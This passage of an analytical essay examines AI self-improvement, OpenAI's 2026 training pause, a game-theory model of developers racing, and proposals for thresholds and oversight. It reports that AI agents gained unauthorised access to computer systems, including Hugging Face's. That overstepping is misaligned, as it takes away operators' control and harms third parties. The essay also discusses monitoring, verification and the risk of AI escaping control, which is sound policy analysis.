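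Science usually recovers from such mistakes because later experiments expose them. In alignment, developers may learn that an assessment was too optimistic only after they release a dangerous model. This part of the argument is strongest for systems much more capable than today's. Misalignment in current models is often found before it does great damage, and developers can learn from it, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the lessons will apply to models beyond human level.

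Conitzer has a simpler objection to fully automating alignment research. If people hand it over entirely, building the AI that takes it over will be their last piece of alignment work, and he doubts they could get that system right while they have so little idea of what RSI would lead to. He accepts that help from AI is worthwhile, and that some automated alignment is better than none if RSI goes ahead anyway.

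The laboratories reply that alignment has improved alongside general ability in the past. Pachocki points to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made early assistants usable, and to chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible only with reasoning models. OpenAI adds that an automated AI researcher can also work on safety, but concedes that it can't assume safety will keep pace. Pachocki wants people to stay involved, which partly answers Conitzer but not Bowkis and colleagues, because in their plan people review the research at every stage and still miss the errors.

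They see two possible ways to train agents for such work. Developers could train on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, but they would need to predict when it does. Or they could split a hard judgment into smaller ones, for instance by having two AIs debate it before a human judge, but existing methods of this kind lack a way to combine the smaller judgments when their errors are related.

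The first approach is circular. Pachocki says that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training, and that people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. But developers would need such a theory to know whether they could trust that help. They could partly avoid this problem by giving agents well-defined tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, and having people judge what the results mean. The shortage of reviewers would remain, but they would have less to judge.

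### OpenAI's pause

Developers who doubt their safeguards can also stop. OpenAI did so temporarily in the summer of 2026 and published figures on what happened. In July, it had discovered that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to computer systems, including some at the AI company Hugging Face.

On July 20, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs needed, then restored it with tight restrictions. For two weeks, it halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its research systems. OpenAI reports that the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply, so its staff could evidently still stop the training.

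The halt covered only some research, and most of the computing used for Astra, the new model, during those weeks went to testing the safeguards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on August 18. By then, OpenAI also required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, not just at the end.

OpenAI imposed a second restriction on August 7, confining Astra to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

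These percentages also imply that the total fell by only about 2%. If Astra-class models started with 100 chips, they lost about 59, while the other models gained about 50. Since that gain was a 17.2% rise, the other models must have started with about 293. The total therefore went from 393 chips to 384.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* calls this a measurement of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI was trying to keep a possibly dangerous model in secure surroundings, and work on other models doesn't defeat that purpose. But such a restriction looks like a weak way to slow self-improvement, because researchers can develop a better training method on a weaker model and use it on the stronger one later. The figures cover one week and count chips rather than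 progress, so they don't show how much research slowed.

Stopping may also become harder as companies rely on AI for security. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A company in that position would lose most of its defences if it switched off every model, so it would need to decide in advance which systems to keep running.

### When a rival might continue

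A company that stops also has to consider other companies that continue. When OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that by late September both companies had reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety.

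Conitzer models the choice as a game between two developers, each deciding whether to start full RSI. Each start gives a benefit of 1 only to the developer that starts, and does expected damage *r* to both. The table gives one developer's payoff, and the rival's is the mirror image. In the first three columns, the damage from two starts adds up. In the last column, two starts are no more dangerous than one.

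| | *r* = 1/4 | *r* = 3/4 | *r* = 3/2 | *r* = 3/2, damage doesn't add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
| Only this developer starts | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Only the rival starts | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With *r* = 3/4, the developer loses 1/2 by starting and 3/4 by holding back if the rival starts. If the rival holds back, the developer gains 1/4 by starting and nothing by holding back. Each does better by starting whatever the other does, yet both end up with −1/2 when they could have had 0, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

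If the damage adds up, starting changes a developer's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the rival does, so developers who care only about their payoffs start whenever *r* is below 1. Both starting is worse than neither starting when 1 − 2*r* is negative, or *r* is above 1/2. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. When *r* is below 1/2, both developers are better off for having started. When *r* is above 1, each does better by holding back even if the other starts, so mutual restraint is stable without any agreement.

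The last column describes a danger that is the same however many developers start. Perhaps RSI always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which. Once the rival has started, holding back gives up the benefit without reducing the danger. If the rival hasn't started, a developer that goes ahead takes on damage of 3/2 for a benefit of 1. This is what game theorists call a Stag Hunt, in which both restraint and a race are stable because neither developer gains by changing course alone.

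Conitzer thinks this is closer to the argument that a company might as well go ahead because others will anyway. He compares it to two tenants who burn candles in a house that may be extremely flammable. It would be odd for them to start if they knew the danger, but they might carry on from habit if the candles used to be tiny. AI companies may likewise expect one another to push ahead because they always have.

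The truth probably lies between the two versions. Suppose the second project to start adds a share *k* of the damage done by the first. If a rival has already started, going ahead changes a developer's payoff by 1 − *kr*. When *r* is 3/2, this is positive only if *k* is below two-thirds. A race can therefore sustain itself only if the projects' dangers overlap a lot.

These cases call for different remedies. In a Stag Hunt, a developer that has good evidence of its rival's restraint will want to hold back too. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the same evidence isn't enough, because the developer still gains by starting. To hold back, it must also expect a penalty for starting, or expect its rival to start in response.

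The model leaves out disagreement about *r*, which may be the biggest difficulty in practice. A developer that estimates *r* at 1/4 will start regardless of what others do. A more worried rival that estimates it at 3/2 may then start too, if it thinks the danger is the same whether or not it joins. The decision to start therefore depends on the least worried developer. The model also includes only damage to the two developers. Everyone else shares the danger but has no say, so starting may be worthwhile for a company and still be bad for the world.

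### Offers to slow down

Anthropic has made an offer that suits a Stag Hunt. It expects that it would slow or temporarily pause its work if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and there were a reliable way to verify that they had. It argues that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was in the lead.

A shared pause would require laboratories in several countries to agree on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. They would also have to detect cheating, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification is possible, but says such arrangements took decades to build.

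OpenAI's figures suggest that a company could truthfully report cutting the computing for its most advanced model by 59% while using almost as many chips as before. Inspectors would have to check for this, and an agreement to slow research would need to cover total computing, or at least specify how the company may use the freed chips.

Pachocki instead wants to turn the companies' safety frameworks into widely mandated safety standards that a developer must meet before it continues. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Until such standards exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, because he believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

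Under Anthropic's offer, a company slows down when its rivals do. Pachocki's proposal would have a company slow down when its own safety evidence is too weak, even if no rival has that problem. The second rule fits the danger better, but in the voluntary period a company that follows it must accept a loss that its rivals may not share. OpenAI accepted such a loss in the summer, but only briefly and after an incident.

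Either arrangement needs someone outside the company to check it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving evaluators such as METR lasting access like an employee's, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The last point is the most serious because it weakens the comparison with banks, which can't dismiss their regulators.

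METR has nevertheless published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, so its access has some value even though it can't enforce anything. Cotra sees an earlier problem, which is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and companies' claims about this are mostly too vague to verify. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge it and competitors can copy safeguards that work.

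### Thresholds and a draft law

For now, companies set most of the rules on self-improvement themselves. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of research due to AI. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 policy, the doubling is measured against the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic also meets the threshold if it expects such a doubling, and AI need only be a plausible cause.

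Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks that it already has, and METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had done so by July 15. Such disagreements arise easily because the threshold depends on what caused a speedup. Anthropic makes the official judgment and can also change the rule, as it did between its last two risk reports.

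Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the highest level for self-improvement if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. The fivefold speedup is well above the doubled pace that Anthropic treats as a warning.

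All such thresholds depend on measurement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A developer could therefore cross a threshold before its tests showed it.

In the United States, the proposed SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, which Transformer published in December 2026. The act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike METR, they would not need a company's permission.

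As of December 4, 2026, the SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and none of the three major proposals in Congress, including this one, had become law. To use the power over capability growth, officials would need an agreed measure of capability, and they would face the same difficulties measuring it that the companies already have. Most of the act's measures would also take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it that week, they would have begun in June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.
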